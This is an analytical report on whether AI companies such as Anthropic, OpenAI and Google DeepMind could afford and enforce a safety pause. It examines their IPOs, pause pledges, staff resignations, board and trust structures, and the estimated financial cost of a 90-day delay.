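The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. OpenAI's policy now lets it adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of advertising profits, so dependence on investors can't explain all of these changes.

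### Calls for an industry-wide slowdown

In June 2026, while preparing to sell shares, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing down. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). The dates for the share filings come from Anthropic and from AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

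| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic announces that it has confidentially filed a draft prospectus |
| 4 June | Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*, which supports having the option to slow or pause |
| 8 June | OpenAI publishes a plan that supports the same option |
| 8 June | OpenAI says it recently filed a confidential draft prospectus |
| September | Amodei calls for a slower pace |
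| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |

Google DeepMind's chief executive had also said he would support a pause. In September the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI joined Amodei's call, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026).

None of the companies offered to pause first. The institute found that the June proposals would take effect only if several well-funded developers, in countries including the US and China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. The companies did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. If a pause required six developers, and each independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance of all six agreeing would be only about 26%.

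Memorandum's *Anthropic's Billion-Dollar Contradiction* (2026) criticises Anthropic for warning that AI was moving too fast and then filing to go public. The filing actually came first, but the two are still in tension. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* rejects the charge of hypocrisy, pointing out that Anthropic had already made a real sacrifice for one of its safety positions.

The companies' position makes financial sense even if they are sincere. By the earlier estimates, a three-month pause would cost patient investors nearly three times as much if their firm paused alone as it would if every firm paused. A firm can therefore strongly want a common rule and still refuse to act without one. Calling for a slowdown is also not an obvious way to sell shares, since AI stocks fell after Amodei's September essay. However, a company about to go public has a legal reason to disclose known dangers,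 because shareholders could sue if it hid them.

Lobbying is a better test of whether a company wants binding rules. The Index's reviewers thought Anthropic was generally supportive of safety regulation and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more hostile to it. OpenAI opposed SB 53, California's AI safety law, and has links to Leading the Future, a political fund. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum dispute Anthropic's good reputation, accusing it of trying to weaken safety laws in Europe, California and New York. A company can want a global pause and still object to a particular bill, but if it opposes most of the bills that governments could actually pass, it gives up nothing by supporting a pause.

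### Resignations

Several employees thought their companies were not doing enough on safety. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that "the world is in peril", according to Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026). The same week the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans to reduce its losses partly through advertising in ChatGPT, which she thought could lead to manipulation of users.

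OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team that month. TechCrunch reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) that the team had only six or seven members. OpenAI moved them to other work and called the change a routine reorganisation.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was speaking for himself when he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk.

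By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

A handful of departures doesn't prove that safety staff are leaving unusually fast. If 10% of Olson's 373 people changed jobs in a normal year, about 37 would leave. Robinson's criticism deserves more weight than the number of resignations, because the person who writes a company's safety reports sees what the company leaves out of them. But former employees can't easily publish the evidence behind such complaints, and the companies' replies were too general to check.

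### Does safety effort follow the source of money?

Secure funding does not seem to produce better safety practices on its own. Anthropic and OpenAI, which grew on investors' money, scored higher in the Index than Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, even though those three have richer companies behind them.

The companies differ in too many other ways for this ranking to show that outside investors improve safety. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI took safety too lightly, and they would probably have cared about it however they raised money. Elon Musk controls xAI, and his attitude to safety may matter more than SpaceX's finances.

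A company's products also affect its grade. OpenAI and Google run chatbots for the general public and face lawsuits over users' suicides, while Meta has a long record of complaints about children's safety. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it has fewer chances to harm vulnerable people directly. It has also had more reason to withhold a model than companies whose models can't break into software.

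Size distorts the comparison because a large company can afford more safety researchers, but they make up a smaller share of its staff. Mentat reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If its safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall by almost half.

Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of these problems. Google was hugely profitable both when it kept its chatbots private and when it hurried to release Bard. Its finances had hardly changed, but it now had a serious competitor. xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and its place in the Index fell from fourth to seventh. It is too soon to judge the new parent's effect, but the extra money brought no visible improvement.

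Anthropic's finances changed the most, from heavy operating losses in 2025 to nearly breaking even in 2026, and its Index grade was C+ in both years. It abandoned its pledge to pause, but it also withheld Mythos and refused the Pentagon's terms. More money may have made those two sacrifices easier, but it did not make the company willing to slow down alone.

On Anthropic's first day as a listed company, Amodei said that business pressure would not set the pace of AI development, EconoTimes reported. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to check whether the power to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target. By early December, Anthropic had not yet had to report a full quarter's results to its new shareholders.

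## Who can make a company accept a costly delay

Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet have each given a few people the power to put other aims ahead of investors' wishes. That power protects safety only if those people would use it to stop a release and nobody could quickly overrule them.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

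This duty mainly helps directors who already want to be careful. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. In his view, Twitter's directors had to accept Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest and refused. A three-month safety delay is easier to defend, because courts seldom second-guess such decisions even at ordinary companies.

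It is much harder to force reluctant directors to be careful. The law requires them to balance these interests but doesn't specify how much weight to give each, so two boards with the same worrying test results could lawfully make opposite decisions. Delaware's statute protects informed directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved the decision.

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Thousands of investors could therefore bring a case, but they would probably lose.

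Courts also have little experience of such companies. The listed ones, including the glasses retailer Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic. Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of its legal form. Anthropic's record share sale suggests that any discount was tolerable.

### Sam Altman's dismissal and return

OpenAI's board tested its power against staff and investors in November 2023. The directors of a non-profit then controlled the company investors had funded, and no investor could remove them. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

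About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Nobody had the legal right to overrule OpenAI's board. According to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, a Harvard Law Review survey, Altman returned to OpenAI because of Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and a workforce that the company couldn't replace. If the staff had left, the directors would have had almost nobody to run the company.

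However, the dispute is an imperfect test of a safety delay. The directors were not trying to stop a particular model, and an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) think safety was apparently part of the reason. A board that could show staff an alarming test result might keep more of them on its side than one that gave a vague explanation.

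Fried and Reiter call people who can override investors for the sake of a mission "guardians". They argue that guardians can also do too much and defeat their own purpose, although critics usually expect them to do too little. One of their examples is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought the company in 2000 and let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

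At OpenAI, Altman kept his job, and several safety-minded researchers eventually left. Fried said in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the board's attempt to make the company safer probably made it less safe. Both boards acted without first winning over the people whose cooperation they needed, though two cases can't establish a general rule.

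### OpenAI's foundation after 2025

OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the business. Its safety and security committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Fried and Reiter write that directors must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters.

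These powers are stronger on paper than those of Anthropic's trustees. An agreement with California's attorney general sets out some of them, so a public official can object if OpenAI ignores those.

The people who hold these powers are less independent than the structure suggests. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. In Gioino's article, Fried argues that Altman selected the current board and that its members are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023.

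The foundation also owns 26% of the business, a stake worth about $325 billion at the valuation OpenAI was seeking in November. If a delay reduced that valuation by 2%, the foundation would have $6.5 billion less for health research and its other causes, so its directors could sincerely believe that growth serves the public.

Day to day, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee has to notice a problem and step in. Investors can't dismiss the committee, but they can refuse to fund OpenAI's next round. Fried expects that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general of California and Delaware to change the agreement if the structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

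### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to choose most of the company's directors, and is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The lawyers who designed the trust described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a way for experts in AI and ethics to gain control of the board over time.

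The seven founders have a different kind of control through a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, whatever happens to their other shares. The table combines the voting rules with the release process that Sharma describes in his article on the share sale.

| Decision at Anthropic | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Electing four of the seven directors | The trust |
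| Electing the other three | Shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| Judging whether a model's risks are acceptable | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy |
| Going ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway | The same two people, with approval from the board and the trust |
| Dissolving the trust | All seven founders, plus a majority of voting shareholders |

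If the trustees want to stop a release that Dario Amodei wants to go ahead with, in most cases they can't block it themselves. They have to persuade the directors they elected, who can outvote the other three and, if necessary, dismiss Amodei. That could take weeks, and the launch might be days away. The law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board on a release.

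The trust must approve releases that Anthropic justifies by its rivals' behaviour, which is a better-designed check. A company in a close race is especially likely to argue that holding back would achieve nothing, and in that case it needs permission from people who don't profit from the release.

The trust has not always had a working majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Filling all four seats is therefore a simple way to strengthen the trust.

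The rules on who can remove the trust have also changed. In May, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a large enough majority of shareholders dismiss the trustees. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust now requires all seven founders to agree, so outside investors can't do it alone and any one founder can block it. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them.

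An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, faulted Anthropic for keeping the trust's terms secret and for not showing that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic has since published the trust agreement but has not yet shown that the trust can win a dispute.

Few outsiders could make the trustees or the company follow that agreement. To enforce it, an investor must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the lawsuit ends. A tenth of the whole company was worth about $150 billion at the offer price. The threshold is lower because it excludes non-voting shares and some others, but only the very largest investors could meet it. Google's 14% stake may not count, since Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement,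 but members of the public can't.

### Did the share sale protect Anthropic from investors?

In KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Reuters journalists describe Anthropic as insulated from investor pressure. On this view, if its shares fell by a fifth after a safety delay, shareholders could sell them but not replace the management. The company also has enough cash that it wouldn't need to sell more shares at the lower price.

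The protection should outlast the founders. Once most of them have gone, their special share will disappear and directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. By then the trust would be the main power in the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, so it might protect the company from a takeover without pressing for more testing.

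The opposing view is that Anthropic replaced pressure from shareholders with control by people who own large stakes in the company. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If a delay lowered the share price by 5%, each founder would lose more than $1 billion and the average employee about $2.2 million. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to hold back a model.

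The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce the personal loss to about $200 million each. But a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want a high share price. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, so giving shares away would not necessarily reduce his influence.

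Each view is right about a different dispute. If the founders want a delay, shareholders can do little to stop it. If only the trustees want one, they need the support of at least one founder or enough of the voting shareholders, and they must keep the staff from leaving. Anthropic shares some of OpenAI's 2023 weakness because its employees can go to a rival, though some of them joined because of its safety record and might threaten to leave if it skipped a test.

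### Alphabet's founders

Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, control Alphabet, which has no trust or foundation above its board. Their shares carry ten votes each, while ordinary investors have one vote per share or none. Someone who owns 10% of the voting shares, all with ten votes each, has 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else. Page and Brin have long held slightly more than half of the votes this way.

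No shareholder could outvote them if they ordered a safety delay, but nobody could force them to accept one. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the motto was not legally binding. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate more independence for their laboratory, and Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported at the time.

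Google hurried to release Bard after ChatGPT appeared, even though its founders, Page and Brin, had enough voting control to ignore a few bad quarters. Voting control can protect managers from impatient investors, but it doesn't make them willing to fall behind a competitor.

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three companies and concludes that they all eventually choose money when it conflicts with their mission. That slightly overstates the case, because Anthropic withheld Mythos and refused the Pentagon's terms at some cost. But neither case required a trustee or a shareholder to overrule the chief executive.

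### Paying for a pause in advance

Someone with the authority to stop a release may hesitate if stopping it would leave the company short of money. Sharma therefore wants boards to plan for a pause before they approve a launch. The finance chief would work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, computing bills, promises to customers and staff pay. The board would also decide who could override a pause and what would happen to managers who ignored one.

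The table applies this to Anthropic and OpenAI. The assumptions are that a delay stops one quarter's growth completely, existing customers stay, costs remain at their third-quarter level, and revenue would otherwise grow as fast as it did in the third quarter. The figures come from Rijo, Nolan and Dina.

| $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | about 10 |
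| Next quarter's revenue without a delay | 24.9 | about 15 |
| Next quarter's revenue with a delay | 17.0 | about 10 |
| Revenue forgone | 7.9 | about 5 |
| Adjusted operating result during the delay | about +2.5 | −10.9 |

With Anthropic's earlier estimates of 45% growth on revenue of $16.8 billion, the delay would cost $7.6 billion instead of $7.9 billion. Either figure is about 6% of the roughly $131 billion in cash the company had before the November share sale, so it could easily afford the delay.

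OpenAI would forgo less revenue but would still have to cover a loss of about $11 billion, more than half of the $20 billion it was trying to raise. It could raise that amount in advance by selling about 0.9% of the company at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If it waited until the pause had begun and its valuation had halved, it would have to sell about 1.7%, assuming it could still find investors. The cash it needs could be somewhat more or less than its adjusted loss.

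These estimates leave out several costs. Anthropic's computing commitments average $17.7 billion a quarter over the year starting in September, so its costs would probably rise during a pause. Rijo found in the exhibits to the prospectus that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A long enough delay might put some of that money at risk.

The loss could continue after the pause. If Anthropic's growth then resumed at 47% a quarter, its revenue in the following quarter would be $24.9 billion instead of $36.5 billion, a difference of $11.6 billion. The true difference could be much smaller, because growth that fast is unlikely to last and some customers would make their delayed purchases later. The company would also save perhaps $1.2 billion in the first quarter by serving fewer queries.

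Even with these costs added, Anthropic could afford the 90-day pause, while OpenAI would struggle to. A reserve would therefore make more of a difference at OpenAI. At Anthropic, the obstacle is the fear that a rival will use the pause to get ahead.

### Other ways to protect a delay

Investors could ask companies to report what they spend on safety. Delaware already requires public benefit corporations to report to shareholders on their purpose at least every two years, but the board can choose its own measures. A company could also relabel ordinary engineering as safety work, much as Uber labeled a fee as being for safety but never set the money aside for it. The share of chips used for safety research and the number of days outside testers had with a finished model would be harder to inflate. But some investors might treat the new figures as a list of costs to cut.

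Companies could also use pay to encourage caution. A bonus for good safety work would have to be enormous to influence a founder who could lose $1 billion from a small fall in the share price, and it might encourage managers to hide accidents. It would be more practical to adjust staff's sales targets whenever the board orders a delay, so that they aren't punished for caution. Companies could also hold back part of managers' pay for several years and cancel it if the managers had skipped a required test, though that wouldn't help with a catastrophe that came after the money had been paid out.

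If a company set aside money to cover the cost of a safety pause, its managers might spend it on chips instead. To prevent this, an outside trustee could hold the money and release it only during a pause. But a company with weak sales might then declare a pause to get the cash, so an independent evaluator would have to confirm the safety problem. Investors may also object to leaving billions of dollars idle while competitors buy more computing power.

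Compulsory liability insurance could give insurers the power to block a release. If a policy lapsed when a company skipped a test, the company couldn't release the model without finding another insurer. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, nuclear reactor operators carry private insurance and share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant. A similar pool would give AI firms a reason to watch one another. The weakness of this arrangement is that it limits what operators pay for nuclear accidents to about $16 billion in total, a tiny fraction of what an AI catastrophe could cost.

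None of these measures stops a rival from taking the customers of a company that pauses. Fried and Reiter likewise argue that if only one or two firms have guardians, other firms will rush to take the opportunities those firms give up. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of this problem. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists legally enforced safety practices for all developers among the company's aims.

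The details of such a law matter. Anthropic's draft of a US bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that the draft was clearly better than passing nothing.

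Under a rule like that, officials would have to prove the danger while the company kept selling. Under a permit system like California's for driverless cars, the company can't start until the regulator agrees, so it would have a financial reason to finish its tests quickly and well. But a regulator with too few specialists could hold up safe models for months along with dangerous ones, and a national permit would not bind developers abroad who publish their models for anyone to download.
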